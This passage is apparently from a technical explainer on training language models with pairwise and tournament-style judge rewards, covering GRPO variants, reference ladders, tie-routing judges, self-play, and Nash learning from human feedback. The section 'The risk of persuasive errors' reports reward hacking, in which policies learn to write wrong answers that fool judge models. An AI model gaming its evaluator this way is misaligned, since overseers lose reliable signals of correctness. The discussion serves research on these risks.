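Each figure compares the best of ten tournament settings with one run of a baseline. The ten settings averaged 51.8, only 1.1 points above GDPO. A developer who had to choose a setting in advance could expect a result closer to that average.

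Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in both training and these tests, which could favour policies that had learned its preferences. Yang and colleagues therefore had a different model, Qwen3-30B, rescore policies from the first pass. The four tournament policies they retested, all from the version that judges four samples at a time, scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the policy trained by comparing all pairs and 33.5 for the best pointwise method. This is better evidence for tournaments than the main results, because even the weakest of the four beat every baseline. They did not retest the second-pass policies, including the one that scored 55.09. Three rounds of scoring gave almost identical results, which shows that the evaluation was consistent but not that another training run would produce an equally good policy.

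On a benchmark of professional health questions, tournaments scored between 51.1 and 52.5, comparing all pairs scored 51.7, and the best pointwise method scored 50.6. *RankBuffer* reports averages of 56.8 for Tournament-GRPO, 57.5 for ArenaRL and 56.4 for comparing all pairs. Tournaments usually beat pointwise scoring in these experiments, but the choice of format had no consistent effect.

The number of judgments is also a poor guide to training time. With one repeat, the pairs version made seven judgments per question, one fewer than the simplest pointwise method. Yet training took 60 hours, compared with an average of 11 for the pointwise methods, because each judgment involves reading two long reports and each round must wait for the previous round to finish. Comparing all pairs took 89 hours.

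### Why these rewards can't show progress

In ArenaRL, the average reward in every group is 0.5. In the pairs version of Tournament-GRPO, the eight samples always receive a total of seven points per repeat. If every report improves or worsens by the same amount, the rewards stay the same.

Pointwise scores don't have this problem, because the developer can see when a judge's average score rises from, say, 5 to 8 out of 10. This is true even though GRPO subtracts the average, which leaves the update with no more information about the overall level than a ranking provides. A tournament gives the developer no comparable average to track. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against using the reward curve to judge whether training has converged, and rely on separate tests instead.

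### A fixed ladder of reference answers

One way to restore an absolute level is to use opponents that never change. *Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a small set of reference answers, ranging from poor to good, that the developers collect and rank before training. The judge compares each new sample with every reference, and the sample's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

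Suppose the ladder has eight references. Early in training, a typical sample might beat two of them and earn 0.25. If a typical sample later beats six, it earns 0.75, so the average reward rises as the model improves.

A fixed ladder also limits the effect of a single judging mistake. One wrong verdict changes a sample's reward by only one eighth. In a seeded knockout of eight, a wrong verdict in the first round can drop the best sample from first place to fifth and change its advantage from +1.53 to −0.22.

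With eight references, a group of eight attempts needs 64 comparisons, more than twice as many as comparing every pair, while a group of 32 needs 256, about half as many as comparing every pair. *Tournament Style RL* reports that its method did better than existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, compared two ways of scoring a sample by its wins. One matched it against the rest of its group, and the other matched it against answers from a fixed reference policy. With their larger judge and a policy that reasoned before answering, matches against reference answers led to slightly better scores on three chat benchmarks: 39.4 versus 38.7, 11.0 versus 9.0 and 58.1 versus 56.6. The researchers attribute this to a steadier standard of comparison. Eight or 16 reference answers were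 enough for most of the benefit, and using 256 sometimes made results slightly worse.

*RankBuffer* tested both methods and found the opposite. Counting wins within the group averaged 57.7, the highest of any method in the experiment, while comparing against fixed references averaged 51.6, below GRPO with pointwise scores. The references were seven answers per request, taken from a published dataset rather than a reference policy, and may have been too easy to beat. If every sample in a group beats every reference, or loses to every reference, the rewards tie and the group has no effect on training.

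*RankBuffer*'s own method updates the ladder during training. It starts with four ranked references for each request, and the judge decides where each new sample belongs among them. If several samples fall between the same two references, the judge ranks them against one another. A sample that beats the top reference can replace it at the top, and the method drops references that no longer have samples near them. After four passes through the training requests, 82% of the ladder's top tenth consisted of samples from the policy that had extended the ladder upwards.

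This method averaged 57.3, almost the same as ArenaRL, while its judge processed 89 million tokens instead of 155 million. Freezing the ladder after the first pass lowered the average to 55.0. But when the initial ladder came from the policy's own early samples, freezing it raised the average from 55.3 to 56.5, so frequent updates don't always help.

The final reward again depends only on a sample's rank within its group, so the average reward can't be used to measure progress. A developer can instead record where new samples fall on the ladder. If they rise past the original references, the judge is rating the policy's answers higher than before.

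## Comparing attempts that an answer checker cannot separate

A judge can also help on tasks that have a verifier. When all eight attempts at a mathematics problem are right, or all are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal and DAPO discards the group. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Cambridge and Mistral AI kept these groups and had a judge model compare the reasoning in the attempts.

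Tied groups are common in training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a run with 16 attempts per problem in which every attempt was wrong in nearly 45% of groups early on and in about 35% at the end. When Zhou and colleagues used the judge only for ties, they needed it for 43–47% of their groups of eight attempts. Most ties were all-wrong groups at first, and all-right groups became more common as the policy improved.

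### When the judge steps in

The verifier marks all eight attempts first. If some are right and some are wrong, its marks become the rewards and the judge is not used. If the marks are all the same, the judge's comparisons supply the rewards. Either way, GRPO's formula turns the rewards into advantages. This rule limits the judge, which is slower and less reliable than the verifier, to groups of attempts that the verifier cannot separate.

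The routing rule also assumes that the checker is accurate. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that if a checker makes random errors on 5% of attempts, 34% of groups with eight right answers will appear to include a wrong one. The rule would not send those groups to the judge. If the checker marked only one of the eight wrong, that attempt would get an advantage of about −2.5.

The policy was Ministral 3, with 8 billion parameters, and the main judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, with 685 billion. The judge reads the problem, the correct answer and two attempts, then picks the better attempt or declares a tie. It sees each attempt's worked solution but not the much longer thinking before it, because two complete records can exceed 160,000 tokens. ArenaRL's judge read every pair in both orders, while this one reads each pair once, in a random order. This halves the number of readings, but any preference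 the judge has for one position adds random error to the results.

Because that formula divides by the standard deviation, a single verdict can have a large effect. Suppose the judge compares every pair among eight right answers, calls 27 of the 28 matches a tie and picks a winner in the other. The winner gets an advantage of +2, the loser −2 and the other six zero. One close call between two right answers can therefore produce advantages twice as large as the +1 and −1 that right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group.

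### Three opponents instead of seven

In the full tournament, the judge compares all 28 pairs in a group of eight, and each attempt's reward is its win rate. In the live version, the judge compares each attempt, as soon as it is finished, with the best, the median and the worst of the earlier ones. The first attempt has no opponent, the second has one, the third has two and the other five have three each, so the group needs at most 18 comparisons. A group of 16 would need at most 42 instead of 120.

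Raw win rates would mislead here because the opponents are not a random sample. The attempt that finishes third is compared only with the first two, which may both be poor, while a later one is always compared with the current best. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength.

Suppose the judge has compared five attempts in a chain: A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. B, C and D have each won one match out of two, so their win rates are equal. But B's win was over an attempt that beat D, and D's was over the attempt at the bottom. If each win counts in full, the fit gives these rewards:

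| Attempt | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |

The fit includes a penalty that pulls all strengths towards zero. Without it, an attempt that won all its matches would have infinite strength. The program then rescales the strengths so that the best attempt gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

### Results on checked answers

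Zhou and colleagues trained each version for up to 1,500 steps on mathematics and science problems. They tested the policies on three years of AIME, a harder mathematics set called BeyondAIME, graduate-level science questions and coding problems. All these tests have checkable answers, so the results do not depend on a judge's preferences, unlike most of ArenaRL's results.

| Groups judged | Form of judgment | Average judge calls per group | Average score |
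|---|---|---|---|
| None | Verifier only | 0 | 46.3 |
| All | Pointwise scores | 8 | 47.3 |
| All | All pairs | 28 | 51.6 |
| Tied only | Pointwise scores | 3.8 | 51.3 |
| Tied only | All pairs | 12.5 | 53.5 |
| Tied only | Live tournament | 7.7 | 53.9 |

Two of the methods sent only tied groups to the same judge. Having the judge score attempts one at a time gave 51.3, and having it compare them gave 53.5, so comparing added 2.2 points. Scoring them one at a time had already added 5.0 points to the verifier's 46.3, so most of the improvement came from having some signal in the tied groups.

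The evidence for the 2.2 points is thin. Zhou and colleagues report one result for each method, with no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. Full tournaments beat pointwise scores on all six tests, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, but all six results come from the same two trained policies. The full and live tournaments should give similar signals, yet the full version scores 3.2 points higher on AIME 2024 and the live version scores 4.4 points higher on AIME 2026.

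An unrelated experiment shows how misleading a single training run can be. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) first measured a gain of 6.0 points over GRPO with one seed, but the average gain over three seeds was 1.7. Their results were probably noisier than those of Zhou and colleagues, because they used a smaller model and graded one answer per problem, whereas Zhou and colleagues averaged over 16 on most tests. But averaging over answers does not reduce the variation that comes from training with different seeds.

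The pointwise method was also a weak baseline. Its judge could give only 1 for a completely correct attempt, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for a wrong one. When the verifier had already found all eight answers in a group wrong, the judge could easily give them all 0. Many ties do seem to have remained, because the policy had to write 908 attempts to fill each training batch with the verifier alone, 660 with routed pointwise scores and about 460 with routed tournaments. Part of the 2.2 points may therefore come from breaking more ties, which a ten-point scale might also have done.

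The gain of more than seven points over the verifier alone is better supported, because it is much larger and two other judge models also produced substantial gains. But judged rewards do not always help. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), a judge that gave partial credit led to 31% accuracy, compared with 34% for a plain right-or-wrong reward.

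Routed tournaments also shortened each training step by 27–41% because the policy generated half as many attempts. That figure doesn't account for the hardware needed to run a judge more than 80 times the policy's size.

### When every attempt is right

A right answer can rest on bad reasoning. In a blind audit by Son and colleagues, annotators read solutions to 100 problems that four models had all answered correctly. They found unresolved errors or insufficient support in 32% of the solutions from the model trained with GRPO. An answer checker rewards these flawed solutions as much as the sound ones, so a judge that can spot the flaws adds useful information. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that scoring the whole solution worked better than checking only the final answer.

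Zhou and colleagues give a milder example. The problem is to count the functions of the form ln(x² + 1) that have exactly the values 0, 1 and 2, and both attempts correctly answer nine. Only one states that the domain may contain no points except those that produce these values, and the judge picked it for its completeness. That preference is reasonable, but training on it makes the other solution less likely, even though its answer is right and its argument lacks only one sentence.

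### When every attempt is wrong

When every attempt in a group is wrong, training makes the wrong answers that the judge prefers more likely. Garg and colleagues found the same problem in GRPO with graded rewards. In one of their early batches, 18% of the samples were failures with positive advantages. Reasoning Arena doesn't have their floor on the baseline, which would keep the judge's ranking but make all eight attempts less likely, the worst ones most of all.

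Whether this does harm depends on why the judge prefers the winners. One of the problems is to count the possible final scores on a ten-question quiz in which a right answer makes the next question harder and more valuable. The correct answer is 27. One attempt notes that counting the cases is complicated and guesses 41. The other reports a pattern from small cases, that n questions allow 2n scores, and answers 20. The judge preferred the second because 20 is closer to 27 and the attempt "shows some logical reasoning".

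The pattern holds for one, two and three questions but fails for four, which allow nine scores instead of eight. Trying small cases is a good habit, and rewarding it might help the policy solve similar problems later. But the attempt shows almost no working, and training also reinforces its confident claim of an untested pattern. In a counting problem, an answer closer to 27 is not evidence of better reasoning.

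*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on a more definite measure, the position of the first wrong step. A judge reads a reference solution, finds that step in each failed attempt and gives more credit the later it comes. By this standard the two quiz attempts might score about the same, since both describe the rules correctly and then guess. Across five models, the method raised average scores by 0.7–2.5 points over GRPO, though scores on some individual tests were lower. Chen and colleagues say that the method helps least when attempts go wrong early, because there is little correct work to reward.

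Ranking may be less informative when every answer fails. *RuACT* (2026) studied training on medical questions, where a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge found differences in quality between the answers in 71% of cases where all of them met a criterion, but in only 29% of cases where none did. Stating the missed criterion in the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1% to 91%, so *RuACT* trains the policy to imitate a copy of itself that is given the criterion. This method is better suited to adding a missing piece of medical advice than to solving a hard mathematics problem, where the only comparable hint might be the solution.

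Zhou and colleagues did not train separate versions on all-right and all-wrong groups, so their results don't show which kind of group produced the gain, or whether rewarding the best wrong attempts helped at all.

### The risk of persuasive errors

A policy can learn to make its mistakes look better instead of making fewer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school mathematics with rewards from judges that could not see the correct answers. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate for the smallest policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. This judge still accepted a larger policy's tidy solution whose last step gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of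 41.

Reasoning Arena has two protections that Wang's setup lacked. Its judge is given the correct answer, and the verifier takes over as soon as one attempt in a group is right. A persuasive wrong solution can therefore earn a positive advantage only on problems where all eight attempts fail. On those problems, the correct answer does not help the judge rank the attempts, so it has to assess their reasoning. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that judge models often reward proofs that look authoritative despite serious logical flaws. The policy could also carry habits learned on the hardest problems over to others. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that learned to write answers that misled several judges, including ones not used in training.

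Test scores rose, so any such harm did not outweigh the benefits for accuracy. The scores do not measure whether the policy's remaining wrong answers became more convincing. A blind audit of the policy's reasoning before and after training could check this, but Zhou and colleagues report only examples.

### A judged win rate in every group

*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines the two signals without routing. Its policy is a 7-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about audio recordings. An attempt earns one point for the right answer, one for the correct format and up to one more for its win rate against the other seven attempts at the same question. A copy of the policy judges each pair of attempts in both orders, which takes 56 calls per question. Every 200 steps, the current policy replaces this copy unless the current policy is less accurate than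 the copy on a batch of training questions.

Since the win rate is worth at most one point, a wrong answer can never outscore a right one in the same format, but it can still get a positive advantage. If one attempt in eight is right, a wrong attempt that loses only to the right one scores about 0.23 above the group's average. Reasoning Arena, by contrast, never rewards a wrong answer in a group that has both right and wrong answers.

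Fan and colleagues don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so near-ties have much less effect than in Reasoning Arena. If eight right answers tie in every match but one, the winner's advantage is only 0.07. By comparison, a right answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong gets an advantage of 0.5 before the judge's contribution is added.

On 1,000 questions from the audio benchmark MMAU, the method scored 76.1%, compared with 74.6% for training on answers and format alone. The difference is 15 questions, with one training run for each, and the team chose a refresh interval of 200 steps after trying five intervals on this same test. On three other benchmarks, which were not used to choose the interval, the gains were 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points. No version used pointwise self-scores, so the experiment tests whether the policy's own judgments help, but not whether comparing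 outputs is the best way to collect them.

The judge is given the recording, so it can reject an attempt that mentions a sound that isn't there. Three human annotators agreed with its choice in all four cases they checked, but four cases are too few to measure its reliability. Unlike Reasoning Arena's judge, it is not given the correct answer. It is also a recent copy of the model that produced the attempts, so when all eight are wrong, it may well make the same mistakes.

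## Training a model to win comparisons with itself

AudioRSI bases part of each attempt's reward on its win rate against other attempts by the same policy, so the competition gets harder as the policy improves. Such training pushes the policy towards the best answer if the judge's preferences are consistent. But if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the policy may cycle through the three and never settle.

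Paul Christiano described the basic method in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a blog post on the website Arbital that proposed training on human comparisons before he and colleagues did so at scale in 2017. He preferred comparisons because people find it easier to compare two actions than to rate one, a reason the 2017 paper also gives. Another post, *Efficient feedback*, adds that people would have to keep adjusting their scores as the system improved, but could go on making comparisons in the same way.

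### Why only one side of the comparison gets a gradient

Let C(a, a′) be the result of a comparison, positive if the first output is better and negative if the second is. Swapping the outputs reverses the sign, so C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). In the simplest case, a win is +1 and a loss is −1.

When both outputs are drawn from the same policy, any pair is equally likely to come up in either order, so the positive and negative results cancel and the expected score is zero, however good or bad the policy is. A program that tried to raise the expected score by adjusting both sides at once would get a gradient of exactly zero, because any change that helps one side helps the other just as much.

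Christiano's solution is to take the gradient through the first output only:

change in weights ∝ average of C(a, a′) × ∇ log π(a | x)

The method treats the second output as coming from a fixed opponent, which is the current policy. After the update, the new policy serves as both learner and opponent, so the method doesn't need to train a second model.

Either output can play the first role, so the program can use each pair twice. The winner then has an advantage of +1 and the loser −1, the same strict advantages as in the goldfish example. Training on pairs of samples from one policy was therefore already a form of self-play. An output's win rate against the rest of its group, which RankBuffer's most successful baseline used, estimates the same quantity with less noise.

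### What the policy is moving towards

Suppose each output has a score V and a comparison gives the difference, C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′). The opponent's score, V(a′), then acts as a baseline. It doesn't depend on the first output, so it drops out of the expected update, leaving the gradient of the policy's average score. In this case, self-play is the same as maximizing V.

When comparisons are scored as plain wins and losses, the update raises the policy's chance of beating its current version. If one answer beats every other answer more than half the time, its win rate is above 50% whatever mixture of answers the policy writes, so training keeps making that answer more likely.

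Winning comparisons and maximizing a score can still conflict, even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2023) gives an example with three answers whose strengths are 2.20, 0.69 and 0. Suppose a model that tries to be funny writes the best answer one time in three and the worst two times in three, while a model that plays safe always writes the middle one. The funny model has the higher average strength, 0.73 against 0.69, but the safe model wins 50.5% of their comparisons. The best answer's whole lead in strength counts towards the average, but however large that lead is, the answer can win only the third of comparisons in which it appears.

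If preferences run in a circle, no answer beats all the others and no set of scores can reproduce the judge's choices. Christiano proposes treating C as the payoff in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The natural target is the minimax policy, the one with the best result against its strongest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

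Here P(π beats π′) is the probability that an output from π beats one from π′. Because the game is the same for both players, π* wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Researchers also call π* a von Neumann winner. If self-play settles while every answer still has some chance of appearing, it must have settled on π*, because any answer with a win rate above 50% would still be gaining probability.

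Christiano defends this target by arguing that every answer the minimax policy writes is hard to improve on. For any proposed replacement, the original does better against some third answer. He calls the equilibrium the only solution that could be sensible, but adds that it may not be. He was still content with it for most purposes, even when comparisons record only wins and losses.

The defence is fairly weak. It excludes answers that reliably lose to another answer, but it ignores how strongly readers prefer one answer to another. If 51% of readers slightly prefer one piece of medical advice to every alternative and the other 49% consider it dangerous, the minimax policy always gives that advice. Whitfill and Slocum's objection to comparisons therefore also applies to the equilibrium.

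### Three poems in a circle

Suppose that readers prefer poem A to poem B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. A policy writes them with probabilities a, b and c. The win rate of A against this policy is

½a + 0.7b + 0.3c = ½ + 0.2(b − c)

Similarly, B wins ½ + 0.2(c − a) and C wins ½ + 0.2(a − b). All three win rates equal one half only when a, b and c are equal, so the equilibrium is to write each poem a third of the time. A policy that always wrote A would lose 70% of its comparisons with C. Christiano's defence also holds here. C beats A but isn't a reliable replacement for it, because A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and C wins only 30%.

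A simple way to train this policy is to multiply each poem's probability by the exponential of its win rate times the step size, and then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. Start with A at 50% and the others at 25%. C does best at first because it beats the most common poem. As C spreads, B becomes the best choice, and then A again. With very small steps, the policy passes through these points:

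| Point in the cycle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| B at its lowest | 40% | 19% | 40% |
| C at its highest | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A at its lowest | 19% | 40% | 40% |
| B at its highest | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| C at its lowest | 40% | 40% | 19% |
| Back to the start | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The policy circles the equilibrium without getting any closer. The three differences, b − c, c − a and a − b, add up to zero, so the growth rates of the three probabilities cancel and their product never changes. The product is 0.031 at the start and 0.037 at the equilibrium, so the policy can't reach it. With larger steps, the policy spirals outwards because each rescaling slightly lowers the product. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each poem's change by its current probability, which distorts the loop but doesn't remove it.

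### Two ways to stop the circling

One remedy is to average the policies from all of training. After a full cycle, A's probability is back where it started, so its win rate over the cycle must have averaged one half. That is possible only if b and c had the same average. The same argument applies to the other two poems, so each has an average probability of one third, which is the equilibrium.

Game theorists have used this property for decades. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Methods based on regret minimization, which keep a learner's total losses close to those of the best fixed strategy, also have averages that converge. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) places the self-play preference optimization methods of Swamy and colleagues (2024) and Wu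 and colleagues in this family. An exact average is difficult to use with language models because it requires storing many past policies and picking one at random for each prompt. Developers usually want to release the last policy, which may still be circling.

The second remedy subtracts the KL penalty from InstructGPT's training from each output's win rate, where τ is the penalty's strength and μ is the fixed reference policy.

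If the reference writes each poem a third of the time, the penalty pulls the policy inwards as it circles. Near the equilibrium, with a step size of 1, a penalty of τ = 0.01 turns the outward spiral into an inward one, but τ = 0.005 does not. A weaker penalty requires smaller steps. The drawback of the penalty is that, when the reference is lopsided, the policy settles at a compromise between the reference and the original equilibrium.

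### Nash learning from human feedback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying the game as a goal for learning from human feedback. Dudík and colleagues had studied the same solution in 2015 for simpler problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out which won. Munos and colleagues then applied the idea to language models.

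These methods replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers and estimates the share of people who would prefer the first. A preference model can represent circular preferences and should also go out of date more slowly. A reward model's score reflects how an answer compares with the answers in its training data, so the best-fitting scores can change when the policy starts to write different answers. But the share of people who prefer one given answer to another doesn't depend on where the two came from. With limited data, a preference model can still be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

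Their algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent. At each step, it does the following:

1. It mixes the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities. The mixture is proportional to π(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
2. It measures each answer's win rate against this mixture.
3. It multiplies each answer's probability under the mixture by exp(η × win rate) and rescales.

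Munos and colleagues proved that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty, so there is no need to average. With a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1))

With τ at 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after about 8,000 steps, though actual convergence may be faster. The proof assumes that win rates are known exactly and that the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately, and neither assumption holds for a language model.

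The version for language models therefore uses a policy gradient. The policy writes one answer, y, and the mixture writes the other, y′. The advantage of y is

P(y beats y′) − ½ − τ log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x))

Subtracting ½, the win rate of any answer against itself, provides a baseline without a value model.

The team tested this on summaries of forum posts. A setting β controls how much of the reference policy goes into the opponent. At 0, the policy plays against itself, and at 1 it plays against the supervised model from which training started. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, then compared the trained policies with the supervised model and with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model:

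| β | Win rate against the supervised model | Win rate against the reward-model policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent, the supervised model, gave by far the worst result. The resulting policy beat the supervised model less often than the self-play policy did, even though the self-play policy was never compared with that model in training. Once a policy wins nearly every comparison with a weak opponent, the results do little to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. RankBuffer's poor results with fixed reference answers may have the same explanation.

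The evidence that a mixed opponent beats plain self-play is weaker. The best mixture won 59.2% of its comparisons with the self-play policy, but the next setting, β = 0.25, won only 50.4%. The scores don't change smoothly with β, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the best result. Munos and colleagues say they did not tune the methods carefully and did not mean to show that any of them was superior. The reward-model policy also relied on a different learned judge, so its results reflect the quality of that judge as well as the training method.

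They also argue that an equilibrium serves a divided population better. For example, three groups of readers might each have only one firm preference. The first group, 30% of readers, prefers answer 2 to answer 1. The second, 35%, prefers 1 to 3, and the third, also 35%, prefers 3 to 2. At equilibrium, the policy gives answers 1 and 2 with a probability of 35% each and answer 3 with a probability of 30%. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximized this score would always give answer 1. A small change in the size of the groups could make it switch entirely to another answer.

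The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a KL penalty also keeps a policy trained on a reward model from putting all its probability on one answer. At the equilibrium, every reader gets a random draw from the same mixture, so each group doesn't necessarily get the answer it prefers.

### A second anchor

Calandriello and colleagues developed another self-play method, Online IPO, in 2024. The policy writes two answers and a judge picks one. Training compares the policy's odds of writing the winner rather than the loser with the same odds under the reference policy, and moves the logarithm of the ratio between them towards a fixed target. The target is larger when the KL penalty is weaker.

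Tiapkin and colleagues showed that, on each pair of samples, Online IPO has the same gradient as the self-play policy gradient with a group of two, apart from a constant factor and a cap on extreme values. They proved that the method converges when the KL penalty is strong enough. They don't know whether the method really is unstable with a weaker penalty or whether their proof just doesn't cover that case. In the three-poem game the instability is real, because at any fixed step size a weak enough penalty lets the policy spiral outwards.

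A stronger penalty would keep the policy closer to the reference than the developer may want. Their solution, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty for moving away from a target policy that slowly follows the one in training. After each update,

new target weights = (1 − κ) × old target weights + κ × policy weights

where κ is a small number. The second penalty slows the policy while it is changing. When the policy stops changing, the target catches up and the second penalty disappears, so the policy ends up at the same equilibrium as it would with the first penalty alone.

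In simulated games whose preferences no Bradley-Terry model could fit, Nash Prox got closest to the equilibrium on average over 25 random seeds. Every other method, including Online IPO, moved further away from the equilibrium at times. Online DPO, which trains a policy on pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model, diverged.

The differences were much smaller on a real language model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A 2-billion-parameter model judged pairs during training, and a 27-billion-parameter model judged the final policies. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with Online IPO and 53.4% with Online DPO, each with a margin of error of 1.7 points. All three beat the supervised model about 93–94% of the time. The second anchor seems to give a modest improvement, although the margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

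Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of this test because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Sampling from the mixture of the current policy and the reference was the bottleneck. A moving target avoids this slow step because both answers still come from the policy alone.

### When gradient learners settle in the wrong place

Circling is one of several ways gradient learning can miss an equilibrium. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) studied games in which each player repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers to lower its own cost. They proved that in games that are not zero-sum, some Nash equilibria repel gradient learners, so players who start at random points almost never reach them, even from very close by. In simulations of two controllers steering one system, each with its own costs, the equilibrium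 repelled the learners in up to about a quarter of randomly generated games.

Comparison games are zero-sum. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, gradient learners that start near a well-behaved equilibrium always converge to it. However, they can also converge to points that are not equilibria.

For example, suppose one player chooses x to make x² + 2xy + y²/2 as small as possible, while the other chooses y to make it as large as possible. When x and y are both zero, the second player is making the worst possible choice, because any other y would raise the value from zero to y²/2. But when y moves away from zero, the first player moves x in the opposite direction, which turns the second player's gain into a loss, and y moves back. If both players follow their gradients at the same speed, x and y converge to zero.

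This can't happen in the three-poem game when players adjust their probabilities directly. Mazumdar and colleagues note that such games have no false resting points, though players can still circle. Training a language model adjusts its weights instead, and a small change in weights can alter the probabilities of many answers in complicated ways, so the guarantee no longer applies. Sharing weights between the two players doesn't restore it, because similar examples exist for self-play with only two adjustable numbers. Tiapkin and colleagues rule out the problem by assuming that the gradient is large enough to reveal a better policy whenever one exists. It is not known whether large language models meet this condition.

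### How often do preferences run in a circle?

A group's preferences can be circular even if every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three poems in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

If every reader has a consistent ranking, the circle can't be stronger than that, because each reader agrees with at most two of the three preferences and the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. In the example with 70% win rates, they add up to 210%, so at least 10% of the readers must have circular preferences themselves.

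A single judge can have circular preferences if it decides by counting criteria. If the three rankings above are for rhyme, humour and feeling, each poem beats the next on two of the three criteria, and the last beats the first by the same margin. The GPT-5 judge in the test of GOPO counted criteria this way.

Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long disagreed about whether individuals have circular preferences, but they don't measure how often people or judge models have them. Their comparisons of 14 policies with one another do allow a rough check for circles among whole policies. Of the 364 possible sets of three, only two form a circle, and no win rate in either exceeds 51.2%, so both could easily be chance.

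The results of Tiapkin and colleagues also look orderly. Nash Prox beat Online DPO 53.4% of the time, and Online DPO, which had diverged in the simulated games, beat Online IPO 52.8% of the time. From these figures, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that Nash Prox would beat Online IPO 56.2% of the time, and the measured rate was 56.3%. Circular preferences can't have mattered much in this experiment, because Online DPO assumes they don't exist and should have done worse if they had.

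However, these figures are averages over many prompts, so circles on individual prompts can cancel out. A better test would compare three answers to the same prompt. Developers who compare all pairs already have the data, since a group of 16 samples contains 560 sets of three. They would need to repeat each comparison several times, because random errors also create circles. A judge that picked every winner at random would produce circles in 25% of the sets.

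## Comparisons between models of unequal ability

A model that plays against itself always meets an opponent of its own level. When the opponent is a different model, one side may win almost every comparison, and the results then carry little information.

### How a gap in ability weakens the reward

Suppose the learner's reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the Bradley-Terry model, a small improvement in its strength raises its chance of winning, P, at the rate P(1 − P), the slope of the logistic curve. The slope is steepest between equals:

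| Gap in strength | Weaker side's chance of winning | P(1 − P) | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 36% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.018 | 86% |

An improvement that raises a model's win rate against an equal opponent by 1 percentage point raises it by only 0.07 points at a gap of 4, whether the opponent is stronger or weaker. The variance of a single result is also P(1 − P), so lopsided matches are less noisy, but this only partly offsets the smaller gain. Detecting the same small improvement takes 2.4 times as many comparisons at a gap of 2 as it does between equals, and 14 times as many at a gap of 4.

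The last column shows how often all eight samples in a GRPO group would win, or all would lose, if each had the same chance of beating the same opponent. Lazear and Rosen's unequal contestants also responded less to prizes, but they chose to make less effort, whereas the policy gets less information.

### Opponents near the learner's level

Researchers at the Chinese company Zuoyebang tried to keep the gap small in *Elo-Evolve*. Their policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, has a rating on the Elo scale, where 400 points equal 2.3 units of Bradley-Terry strength. For each prompt, the program picks opponent M with probability

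p(M) ∝ exp(−|R(policy) − R(M)| / T)

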